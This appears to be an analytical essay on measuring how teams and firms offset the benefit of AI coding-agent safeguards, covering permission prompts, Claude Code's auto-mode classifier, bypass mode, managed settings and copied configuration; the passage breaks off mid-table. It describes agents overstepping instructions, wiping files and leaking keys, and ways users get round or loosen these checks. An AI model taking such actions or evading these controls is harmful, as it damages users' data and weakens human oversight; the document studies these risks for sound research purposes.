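# Spillover between users when measuring how teams and firms respond to AI agent safeguards

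## What offsetting is and why colleagues complicate its measurement

Offsetting, better known as risk compensation, is the loss of part of a safeguard's benefit because people take more risk, or supervise less, once they have the safeguard. The idea comes from road safety. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper on safety interventions in language models, traces it to the economist Sam Peltzman and to Gerald Wilde. In 1975, Peltzman linked seat-belt laws to more aggressive driving, which the paper says offset part of the belts' protection. In 1982, Wilde proposed that people have a target level of risk and take more risk when a new device makes them safer, which implies that they would eventually cancel out all of the device's benefit.

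The same worry applies to people who hand work to AI agents. A safeguard here is any feature that blocks, checks or asks about an agent's action before it can do harm. A developer who has one may stop watching the agent. The obvious way to measure how much this reduces safety is to give the safeguard to some users, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups. This assumes that one user's assignment does not change what another user does. That is a poor assumption inside a firm, where administrators can set permissions for everyone, teams share configuration files and colleagues pick up each other's habits.

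### What an agent does and who approves it

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. This is the working definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Most of the evidence on supervision comes from coding agents. A developer might ask the agent to fix a failing test. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and the harness, a program around the model, carries it out and returns the result. The model then picks the next action. A session can run to hundreds of these steps.

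The agent works with the user's privileges, so it can delete whatever the user can delete. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of them confirmed incidents. The damage was permanent in 40% of the cases where the reports showed whether it was recoverable. Public reports cannot give a rate of harm, since nobody knows how many sessions went well, but they show the kinds of harm that occur, such as wiped drives, overwritten source code and leaked passwords.

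The oldest safeguard against this is the permission prompt, where the harness pauses before an action and asks the user to approve it. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access. These prompts can be hard to answer well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, contrasts judging a search result, which doesn't change, with tracking a multi-step plan while it executes. The prompt may also omit the relevant fact. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the user sees an ordinary build command, but a malicious dependency in the project uses the build to read the user's private keys.

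Users who tire of permission prompts can approve everything in advance, through broad standing rules or a mode that bypasses permission checks. The model's proposed actions then run without a check, apart from a few built-in exceptions and any rules that forbid specific actions. Users can instead replace the prompts with a classifier, a second model that checks each consequential action before it runs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude Code calls this auto mode. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

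Both kinds of session are unattended because the user does not approve each action. Only the second has a working safeguard that replaces the approval prompt. A count of unattended sessions therefore combines people who have dropped their protection with people who have replaced it.

### The offset share

Three quantities define how much of a safeguard's benefit behaviour gives back. Let H₀ be the harm without the safeguard, H₁ the harm with it, and H* the harm one would expect with it if people went on behaving exactly as before. Then:

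**Offset share = (H₁ − H\*) / (H₀ − H\*)**

The offset share is the harm reduction lost to changed behaviour, divided by the reduction expected if behaviour had stayed the same. If a safeguard should cut harmful actions from 20 a month to 4, but the true figure is 8, the offset share is 4/16, or a quarter. A share of 0 means no offsetting, and a share of 1 means the whole benefit is lost, as Wilde predicts. A share above 1 means the safeguard has increased harm. The share can also be negative if a safeguard makes people more careful, for instance because its warnings teach them what to look for.

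Researchers do not observe H*. They could estimate it by running the classifier over logs from before anyone had it and counting the harmful actions it would have stopped, but a blocked agent tries something else, and the logs do not show what it would have tried. An error in H* affects both the numerator and the denominator. When the safeguard would have prevented little harm even without offsetting, the denominator is close to zero and the share becomes almost meaningless.

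Researchers also need to define "unchanged behaviour" before they collect data. Auto mode is designed to remove the prompts, so it directly causes part of any fall in manual approvals after its introduction. It seems cleanest to count the missing prompts as part of the safeguard and to use "offsetting" only for users' subsequent choices about whether to keep reading the agent's changes, how readily to interrupt it, and which tasks and passwords to hand over. With a safeguard that leaves the prompts in place, such as a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what the agent can reach), careless approval is also a choice and belongs in the numerator.

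### What is known about supervision

The largest source of data is telemetry from Claude Code, which Anthropic studied in February 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic interprets the two trends together as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble.

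That reading is plausible, though the company concedes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway. The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been willing to give it more freedom from the start. The curve tracks experience, and nobody in it received a new safeguard, so it cannot by itself show offsetting.

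In the August figures, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts concern harmless commands that an attentive user would also approve. A better clue is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they can evidently refuse when they read what they are shown.

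These numbers come from a period when users had to take action to avoid the prompts. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default, so the share of unattended sessions will now rise for reasons that have little to do with anyone's attitude to risk.

The evidence linking safeguards to attention comes from what people report about themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% had become less careful about requests over time, which is habituation and can happen without safeguards. But 55.1% were more likely to grant a permission when safeguards constrained risky actions, and 82.2% when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees paid less attention to requests in such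 an environment. This comes closer to offsetting than anything in the telemetry, but it is self-reported by a convenience sample, and granting more permissions may be perfectly sensible if the protections work.

Attention also takes effort, which helps to explain why people use it sparingly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort.

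### Less supervision, more harm?

Anthropic's main experiment gives a reason not to treat a drop in supervision as a rise in danger. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

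Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, since it sells the product and published the numbers in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The test may also have favored the classifier, because no tester stood to lose their own code and clearly dangerous commands are presumably the easiest to classify. Anthropic had earlier found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves each action.

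An independent experiment suggests that the human figure, at least, depends heavily on the setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants decided on each action individually, some relied on automated review, and others wrote standing rules in advance. The rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided case by case and 14.5 points less than automated review. Based on the paper's counts, people deciding case by case stopped roughly 60% of the overreach, far above the earlier 13.6%. Automated review stopped roughly 54%, but the gap between the two is too small to mean much in a sample of this size. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, more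 than a third of them for actions that overreached, so they had more reason to stay alert than a developer facing the eightieth harmless prompt of the afternoon.

Still, the classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers actually approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it allowed. If the testers had stopped reviewing commands and left the classifier to work alone, those 6 commands out of 1,053 would also have gone through. Harm would hardly have increased, even with no human supervision. The harm from losing supervision depends on how many dangerous actions people would have caught that the safeguard misses, and that number is small for people who approve nearly everything.

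Real sessions provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work as much as in their safeguard.

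The error can also run in the other direction. A user who trusts the classifier may give the agent access to a production database and still review its changes as closely as before. Measured supervision then stays the same, but each mistake can do more damage. Behaviour and harm can't substitute for each other as measures, so an experiment has to record behaviour (unattended sessions, interruptions, review of changes, access granted) separately from harm (lost data, leaked secrets, broken services).

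### Whose safeguard, whose harm

Experimenters define an effect by comparing potential outcomes, which are what would happen to the same person under different assignments. In *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020) write the outcome of person *i* as yᵢ(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ), where zᵢ is 1 if that person has the treatment and 0 if not, and z₋ᵢ lists everybody else's assignments. The no-interference assumption holds that, for a given zᵢ, yᵢ is the same whatever the others receive. It is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA).

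Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, share an office. Ana gets the classifier and starts leaving her agent running while she is in meetings. Ben, who has no classifier, sees that nothing goes wrong for Ana and switches his own agent to bypass mode. Ana's assignment has raised Ben's expected harm, because he now takes more risk without the classifier's protection. Let y(b; a) be Ben's expected harm, where b is 1 if Ben has the classifier and 0 if he doesn't, and a is the same for Ana. The assumption that Ana's assignment doesn't affect Ben's harm requires y(0; 1) to equal y(0; 0), but in this example y(0; 1) is higher.

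Once colleagues matter, there is no single effect of the safeguard. There are at least three, and they answer different questions.

| Effect | Comparison for Ben | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Ben with the safeguard against Ben without it, Ana's assignment held fixed | What happens if one user switches it on? |
| Spillover effect | Ana with the safeguard against Ana without it, Ben's assignment held fixed | What happens to a user when a colleague gets it? |
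| Total effect | Both with it against neither with it | What happens if the firm adopts it? |

The pieces add up as follows:

y(1; 1) − y(0; 0) = [y(1; 0) − y(0; 0)] + [y(1; 1) − y(1; 0)]

The first bracket is Ben's direct effect while Ana has no safeguard. The second is the spillover from Ana onto a Ben who already has it. The spillover in the story is onto an *unprotected* Ben, so it is not part of this sum. It can ruin a comparison between the two desks even though it is absent from a firm in which everyone has the classifier. If an experiment gives the safeguard to Ana and withholds it from Ben, researchers never observe the office in which neither has it, which is the baseline the firm needs.

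This difficulty is familiar outside software. Aronow and colleagues discuss a trial in Kenya by Haushofer and Shapiro, who picked villages at random and gave about 400 dollars to a random half of the households in each. Three years later, recipients consumed 235 dollars' worth a month, their neighbours without a grant 188, and households in untouched villages 217. Recipients therefore seem to have gained 47 dollars a month compared with their neighbours, but 18 compared with the untouched villages. Aronow and colleagues call neither figure "the" effect of the grants, and they doubt that a trial with half of each village treated could show what would happen if every household got the money.

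The offset share can likewise be defined for one user or for a firm. For one user, it compares that user's harm with and without the safeguard while colleagues stay as they are. For a firm, H₀ is the harm when nobody has the safeguard, H₁ is the harm when everybody does, and H* is the harm if everybody had it but the whole staff behaved as before. The two shares can differ considerably. Suppose Ana normally reads the changes that Ben's agent makes. If only Ben gets the classifier and Ana doesn't know, she keeps reading them. If the firm announces it for everyone, she may stop, and measuring only Ben's behaviour would miss that loss of protection.

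## Settings that administrators impose on everyone

The administrator of the coding agent in Ana and Ben's office can change how it runs for both developers, without any action on their part, even halfway through an experiment. A policy change can reach several hundred people on the same afternoon, while copying spreads from one colleague to the next.

### How a policy reaches the agent

Claude Code reads its configuration from five levels, which Anthropic ranks in its settings documentation. Managed settings, which an administrator deploys to all users, rank highest, followed by the arguments a developer types when starting a session, the developer's local settings for one repository, the project settings that everyone working on that repository shares, and the developer's own user settings. When two levels set the same value, the higher one applies. However, Claude Code combines permission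 rules, which allow or forbid particular actions, from all levels, so developers can normally add to what the administrator allows.

The administrator writes the policy as a short file of keys and values. According to Anthropic's guide to managed settings, the policy can come from Anthropic's servers, from the device-management system that configures the firm's laptops, or from a file in a system directory. Claude Code checks these sources in that order and by default uses the first one that contains any policy. It ignores the others, except for a few keys, and shows no warning. If researchers install a policy file on the treated users' laptops, the file could therefore have no effect because the firm already sends an unrelated policy from the server. Running the program's status command would show that the file was skipped.

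The delivery route also determines which sessions the policy covers. Sessions on Anthropic's cloud machines don't read the laptop's policy file or device profile, so a policy set only on a developer's laptop doesn't apply to that developer's cloud sessions. Most changes reach running sessions without a restart. According to the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026), settings from Anthropic's servers have applied to Team and Enterprise accounts without an approval prompt since 31 October.

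Four managed keys bear directly on supervision.

| Key | Effect | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| `defaultMode` | Sets the mode in which sessions start | Name another mode at startup, or switch during the session |
| `disableAutoMode` | Removes auto mode | Approve actions by hand, or bypass the checks if the firm permits it |
| `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Removes the mode that skips permission checks | Use auto mode, or write broad allow rules |
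| `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` | Makes Claude Code ignore developers' own permission rules | Switch between the available modes |

In an experiment on auto mode, it is easier to keep the control group out of the mode than to keep the treated group in it. An administrator can make auto mode everyone's starting point with a managed `defaultMode`, which outranks a default in any other settings file. But according to Anthropic's documentation, a mode that the developer names on the command line takes priority, and a keystroke changes the mode of a running session, so developers can still go back to approving actions by hand. To keep everyone out of auto mode, an administrator can set `disableAutoMode`. A session that a developer then tries to start in auto mode opens in Manual, and a session already in auto mode leaves it when the setting arrives.

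The key `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` discards developers' prohibitions along with their permissions, so a user who had forbidden a dangerous command loses that protection unless the administrator adds the same rule to the policy. The setting could affect a large share of staff. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which the company considers essentially equivalent.

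When a policy contains a mistake, Claude Code usually becomes more restrictive. It turns auto mode off if it can't read the value of `disableAutoMode`, and it treats an invalid `defaultMode` as Manual. A typo could therefore send a firm's entire treated group back to approving actions one by one.

Developers can get around these settings. A developer with administrator rights on the laptop can edit the policy file, although many firms' device-management tools will restore it. Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex has its own modes, including Auto-review and Full Access, which an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic compared with auto mode and bypass mode. A developer restricted in Claude Code can switch to Codex, GitHub Copilot or Cursor and work under whatever rules the firm has set there. Strict settings might therefore push risky work into a tool that the experiment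 doesn't record.

### Locks, defaults and mandates

Suppose researchers assign Ana to auto mode and Ben to Manual by editing each developer's user settings, the lowest of the five levels. If the firm has locked auto mode off, Ana works in Manual too. The researchers still list her as treated, but the lock has overridden her assignment. If the lock covers the whole firm, the researchers have no auto mode users there to compare with Manual users.

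A lock on bypass mode harms the study in a less obvious way. Ana and Ben both keep their assigned modes, but neither can now take more risk by skipping the checks. If the researchers measure offsetting by counting bypass sessions, they will find none, even if Ana has started giving her agent passwords that she used to withhold.

A default leaves the choice with the developer, so it shrinks the difference between the groups but may not remove it. If the administrator makes auto mode the managed default, it overrides Ben's user setting, and he starts in auto mode until he notices and switches back. Many people never will. Suppose 90 of every 100 people assigned to auto mode end up using it, and so do 70 of every 100 assigned to Manual. The assignment has changed the mode of only 20 people in 100. If it doesn't affect anyone else's behaviour, the average difference between the groups is a fifth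 of what it would be under full compliance, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many participants. Those 20 people are also unusual, because they were willing to undo their firm's default to follow a study.

If Anthropic ran such an experiment by varying the built-in default, it would have even less control over users' modes than an administrator, because that default applies only when neither the command line nor a settings file names a mode. The experiment would affect only users and firms that had not chosen a mode, and its result might not apply to firms whose security team had already chosen one.

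A mandate is an instruction to staff, such as to use agents every week or to ship more code. It doesn't change the assignments, and it shifts both groups together. If it doubles everyone's use of agents and the risk per session stays the same, all three quantities in the offset share double, so the share stays the same even though twice as much harm occurs.

But pressure to produce may also make users less attentive, which probably does more harm in Manual mode, where the user's attention is the main protection. The gap between the groups then widens, and the safeguard looks more valuable than it would in a firm with less pressure. Whether this is a distortion depends on why the mandate exists. If management would have issued it without the safeguard, the mandate is part of the setting in which the safeguard has to work. If management raised its targets because the safeguard made agents seem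 safe, the extra risk is one of the safeguard's effects, but comparing Ana with Ben can't reveal it because the mandate applies to both of them.

### When the administrator relaxes

Raising targets in this way is a form of offsetting by the firm itself. The administrator can do much the same by responding to a new safeguard with looser settings for all staff, including those who don't have the safeguard.

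In a firm where half the developers use auto mode and half use Manual, auto mode's classifier may help keep problems rare enough that the administrator adds a managed rule letting the agent run any Python command without asking. Little changes for the developers in auto mode, because it ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code and the classifier keeps checking those commands. But the developers in Manual lose the permission prompt and have no classifier to check the commands in its place.

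Let y(z; r) be a developer's expected harm, where z is 1 with the safeguard and 0 without it, and r describes the firm's rules, either strict or loose. After the new rule arrives, an experiment compares y(1; loose) with y(0; loose). The firm wants to compare its present state with what it had before the safeguard, when the rules were strict:

y(1; loose) − y(0; strict) = [y(1; loose) − y(0; loose)] + [y(0; loose) − y(0; strict)]

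The experiment estimates the first bracket. The second bracket is the additional harm that loose rules cause to someone without the safeguard. It is positive in the Python example, so the experiment overstates the safeguard's value to the firm as a whole.

A small trial can also mislead researchers because an administrator who hardly notices it will leave the rules alone. The researchers then measure the safeguard under strict rules that the firm might loosen after a full rollout. Any harm from loosening them would occur after the trial had ended, so the researchers would not measure it.

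Administrators can also loosen the safeguard itself. As Anthropic's configuration guide describes, they can configure the classifier with the repositories, storage buckets and domains the organisation trusts, so that it stops blocking routine internal work. This is often sensible, but auto mode may then be a different safeguard in each firm, and a trial across many firms averages over these versions.

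The telemetry, surveys and experiments on supervision described earlier cover individual users and don't measure how administrators react. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published on the day it announced the change of default, has the closest material on firms. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had considered it too dangerous to let engineers skip permissions outright. One of its engineers, Kai Zhou, was building a checker to approve the routine 90% of actions and send sensitive ones to a person. He shelved it when auto mode arrived, and now leaves agents working overnight. One ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests (proposed code changes for colleagues to review).

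A firm that was offsetting would behave roughly this way, removing a planned human check and letting the agent run longer unsupervised. The same change would be a sound decision if the classifier catches more than a tired reviewer does. The stories also include some cases of tighter control. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, in their settings. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto returns to checking every action by hand when he works on production infrastructure.

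None of these accounts reports how many rules or harmful actions there were before and after the change, and Anthropic had a clear incentive to choose satisfied customers. I would treat them as examples of how administrators might respond, not as evidence of how often they respond that way.

 

Dated copies of a firm's managed policies from before and after it adopts a safeguard would allow a proper measurement. Since 17 September 2026, Claude Code has been able to log which managed settings source applied, and a firm can choose to include the redacted contents in the log. But administrators can also turn telemetry off for everyone. Firms that do this drop out of the usage data, and they may well be the more cautious ones.

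### The change of default in 2026

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode began as a research preview for the Team plan on 24 March 2026 and became generally available on 10 July. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless someone had set another default. Enterprise customers and those who used Claude through its API or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock still had to opt in, because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change.

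The difference lasted just over six weeks. Anthropic's changelog records that on 28 September auto mode became the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, again unless a setting names another mode. Auto mode is therefore no longer opt-in for these sessions on Enterprise. The exception is organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, whose sessions start in Manual unless somebody chooses otherwise.

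Anthropic set a separate timetable for its other apps, announcing on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most of them the following week for Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached their organisations.

Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, without waiting for a vendor to do so. Evan Magnussen, its platform engineering manager, told Vorwerck that he and most of his colleagues now use the mode in every session. Garner had given all staff Claude Code in February, connected it to core systems such as Salesforce and Snowflake, and encouraged people to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive parts of their jobs.

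If an experiment had assigned Garner's employees to groups individually, a managed default would have overridden their user settings, and a company-wide push would have raised agent use in both groups. Garner granted broad access in the February rollout, before auto mode launched, so it can't have done so in response to the new safeguard. An analyst who looked only at how much Garner's staff delegate today could easily mistake that delegation for offsetting.

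The weeks between 14 August and 28 September offer an imperfect natural experiment, with Team users as the treated group and Enterprise users as the controls. Firms choose their plan, and Enterprise customers are presumably larger and more likely to employ security staff. The plan also didn't fully determine who had the safeguard, because Team administrators who had already set a default kept it, and Enterprise administrators could switch everyone to auto mode at any time. Anthropic had told Enterprise administrators in August that it planned to change their default in the coming month, so some may have revised their policies early.

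Until 22 September, the default model also differed by plan: Pro and Team Standard accounts used Claude Sonnet, while Enterprise accounts used Opus. The price of the safeguard differed too. Anthropic stopped charging Team users for the classifier's extra processing on 7 August, but did not introduce a free version as the default for Enterprise until 19 September. If Team users had fewer accidents than Enterprise users in early September, the classifier, the model, the firms' policies or the kind of firm could each be the reason.

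Analysts could compare how much each group *changed* after 14 August, which would remove differences that stay constant, such as firm size. This comparison would not remove the effects of the new default model or the new price, since both were introduced before the six weeks ended.

Anthropic's productivity claim has a similar problem. The company reports that among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, but it describes no adjustment for plan or policy. Some of those users chose auto mode because they already liked to delegate, while others, as at Garner, had an administrator who chose it for them. Comparing only Team firms would hold the plan fixed. But the Team firms that stayed in Manual after 14 August include those whose administrators had pinned it, and such administrators probably keep tighter rules on other things too.

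## Settings and habits that colleagues copy

Ana can change how Ben's agent runs without being an administrator. If she adds a permission rule to a repository they both work on, Ben receives it the next time he downloads the latest version. He may also copy her personal settings into his own, or notice how rarely she checks her agent and do the same. The repository's history records changes to shared files, but imitation usually leaves no record, so most of the evidence for it is indirect.

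### The settings file in the repository

Teams can keep a shared settings file, `.claude/settings.json`, alongside their code. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, everyone who clones the repository gets the file's permission rules, plugins and hooks (scripts that run at fixed points in a session). A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule requires a prompt for approval, and an allow rule lets the action run without a prompt.

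Each developer can also have a personal file for the project, `.claude/settings.local.json`, which outranks the shared one and normally stays out of commits.

| In the shared file | When it applies to Ben | What his personal project file can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deny and ask rules | At once, in every session | Add further rules, but not remove these |
| Allow rules | After he trusts the folder | Add an ask or deny rule for the same action |
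| A single value, such as the model | At once | Replace it |
| Auto or bypass mode as the default | Never | Nothing, since it can't set these modes either |

Ben can't remove Ana's rules by leaving them out of his own file, because Claude Code combines the lists from all the files. He can add stricter rules, but if the team's file requires a prompt for a command, his own allow rule won't remove that prompt.

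With the trust step, a team file's allow rules take effect for each person only after they have trusted the folder itself. Anthropic notes beside its example of a team file that trusting a parent folder isn't enough. This step protects developers who download a stranger's code, but it probably does little to stop a colleague's rule. Ben will almost certainly trust the repository he works in every day, and he makes one decision about the folder instead of judging each rule.

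Some safeguards can spread between users through a settings file in a shared repository. Anthropic's example team file includes a sandbox, for instance. If researchers give one developer a sandbox and she commits the setting, a teammate in the control group gets it too, which contaminates the comparison. Auto mode can't spread this way, and bypass mode no longer can. Before version 2.1.257, Claude Code accepted bypass mode from any settings file, so a single commit could remove the permission checks for a whole team.

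Looser rules can spread in the same way. Ana, who works in auto mode, may commit a rule allowing any Python command without noticing that it removes Ben's prompts for those commands in Manual mode.

A developer can add an allow rule to the team's shared settings file without opening it. When a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" at a prompt in the terminal, Claude Code saves the new rule to their personal settings file. The VS Code extension lets them choose where to save it, including in the shared file. If Ana saves a rule there and commits the file, the rule applies to her whole team. Claude Code also reloads settings files when they change, so her teammate Ben's permissions can loosen in the middle of a session.

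Developers on the same repository can still get different rules. Claude Code reads the shared file from the folder where the session starts, so a developer who starts in a subfolder misses a file stored at the top of the repository. A cloud session on one repository generally reads the file, but a session on several repositories in Anthropic's cloud does not apply their permission rules. Researchers therefore need to know where Ben started his sessions, as well as what his team committed, to determine which rules applied to him.

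### How often teams share permissions

Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues searched 36,710 public software repositories in March 2026 and found agent configuration in 4,738 of them (*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, 2026). Only 472 (3%) of the 15,591 items they collected were settings files. Of the 2,525 repositories that used Claude Code, 415 (16.4%) had a settings file, while 95.6% had a context file, which contains plain-language instructions for the agent.

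Even 16.4% probably overstates how many of these teams share permission rules. The count can include another tool's settings in the same repository. The search method described in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) also picks up personal files that someone has committed. Claude Code keeps hooks in its settings files too, so a file may contain hooks but no permission rules.

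Public repositories also omit some configuration. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that 20% of projects with agent files exclude all of them from commits. Private firms may also differ from open-source projects, because a platform team could add a settings file to every repository. Committed permission rules seem to be uncommon in open source, but these figures are not a reliable estimate of the rate in private firms.

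Teams usually share the instruction file, but copying it does not copy permission settings. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code. A language model identified 870 security rules in them, and two security practitioners checked a sample of its labels. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how strictly Yan defined a match. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Never run npm publish", but "never put customer secrets in logs" depends on the model's judgement. Even where a control exists, the developer may not have switched it on.

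Copied instructions can still change how much harm an agent does. Yan cites research in which removing one sentence about the limits of an agent's task raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1%. If Ben copies Ana's instructions, his agent may behave better even though his permissions haven't changed. He may also supervise it less because he believes the instructions protect him, although many of them are only requests to the model.

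### Following colleagues at Microsoft

The best data on whether engineers follow their colleagues concern the choice to try an agent. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI to its own engineers in early 2026. The study covers tens of thousands of people, but its analysis of adoption is limited to Copilot CLI.

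For that analysis, the researchers started with all employees whose job title was software engineer. They removed two large divisions with broad access to Claude Code, other current licence holders, and people who had lost a licence, because these engineers faced a different choice. They also left out anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January, and followed the rest until 29 April.

Their model is a weekly hazard model, which estimates the chance that someone who has not yet tried the tool will try it in a given week. Each engineer contributes one row of data per week until the week of first use, then leaves the sample. In words, the model is:

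**log odds of first use = week + division + engineer's own traits + colleagues' recent use**

The week term controls for company-wide momentum, and the division term for lasting differences between broad divisions. The engineer's traits are career stage, years at Microsoft, earlier pull requests and earlier use of Copilot in a code editor. Colleagues' recent use is measured over the previous 14 days.

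An engineer's odds of first use were 54% higher if a quarter or more of their review partners had recently used the tool than if none had. Review partners are people with whom the engineer had exchanged at least three code reviews before the rollout. The odds were 216% higher, or 3.16 times as high, if more than a quarter of colleagues under the same second-level manager had used it, and 82% higher if the direct manager had. If the weekly chance of first use were 2%, a 216% increase in the odds would raise it to about 6%.

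These are strong associations, but similar people often work in the same teams. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate influence from this similarity, which would take methods or data that their study lacks. Another reason for caution is that use among review partners, who see a good deal of each other's work, predicted adoption less strongly than use in the wider group under a second-level manager, where many people may never work together. A shared directive, a training session or similar projects could explain part of that pattern. The pattern isn't decisive, because the three groups overlap and the model estimates their associations together.

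The study measures whether engineers used Copilot CLI, but not which permissions they granted it or how closely they checked its work. All three researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they disclose that this may have shaped their interpretation.

Supervision habits could spread more easily than the tool itself, because changing a permission mode takes one keystroke, much less time than learning a new tool. The habits are also harder for colleagues to see. Ben may learn from a pull request that Ana uses an agent, but he will rarely learn how many of its actions she approved.

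The sessions Ben does see could easily mislead him. Suppose an agent without permission checks causes serious damage in one session out of 500. If Ben watched 50 such sessions, he would still have a 90% chance of seeing no damage. If Ana's sessions have the classifier, her clean record is even weaker evidence of what would happen if he switched his own agent to bypass mode.

### Pasted configuration

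Pasting is easier to detect than imitation because researchers can search for identical files. Madatha (2026) did this in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, using 10,008 public repositories that contained 6,145 agent configuration files. The paper found that 10.1% of the tracked files were exact duplicates across repositories, after adjusting for forks (copies of whole repositories), and that 75.5% of clone pairs crossed organisational boundaries.

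The first figure is a share of about 30,581 files, of which 24,436 are GitHub Actions workflows, which mostly automate jobs such as building and testing code. It therefore doesn't measure how many of the agent files someone copied. The 3,075 duplicates the study found could, in principle, include none of the agent files or half of them.

The 75.5% includes forks and gives large groups of copies a lot of weight. A single template in 300 repositories would produce 44,850 pairs, more than half of the study's 88,517. The other 24.5% of pairs, which fall within one organisation, may be more informative about spillover inside a firm. The repositories had 9,357 different owners, so two chosen at random would almost never share one. A figure as high as 24.5% therefore suggests that copying is concentrated inside organisations, although one company's template could account for many of these pairs.

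Madatha found permissions in only 31 of 6,145 agent files (0.5%), using a parser that the paper describes as fragile and that may have missed some. The result fits with the small share of settings files in Galster and colleagues' dataset. Most of the files that people could be copying are instructions. Madatha works for an IT services firm, Happiest Minds Technologies, and proposes a system for managing this kind of copying, so has a reason to present the problem as widespread.

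Researchers also can't tell from identical files who copied whom. Anthropic publishes example settings files and invites readers to copy the parts they want, but warns that none is a recommended baseline. The same ready-to-paste project file appears in the appendices of two research papers, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026). It turns on a sandbox and allows all shell commands except common download commands.

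If Ana and Ben both paste that file from a paper, their settings will match even though neither influenced the other. If Ana instead looks for a template because she has been given a new safeguard, and then passes it on to Ben, that is spillover. The two final files could be identical in either case. (Copying between firms also threatens experiments that randomise whole organisations.)

### The rise in personal allow rules

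In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic reported that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. It also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

One would expect the share of users with a rule to grow whether people copied each other's rules or acted alone. At June's level, growth of one point a week means that about 2% of the users without a rule write one each week, and they may just be tired of prompts. As long as most people keep their rules, the share will rise even if nobody sees a colleague's settings.

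Let *s* be the share of users who have a rule. If people write rules independently, *s* grows each week by a(1 − s), where *a* is the chance that someone without a rule writes one that week. If they copy each other, *s* grows by b·s(1 − s), where *b* is the copying rate, because people without a rule also need to come across someone who has one. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.04, both models give about the growth that Anthropic reported, but they differ at other values of *s*.

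| Share with a rule | Weekly growth if users act alone | Weekly growth if users copy |
|---|---|---|
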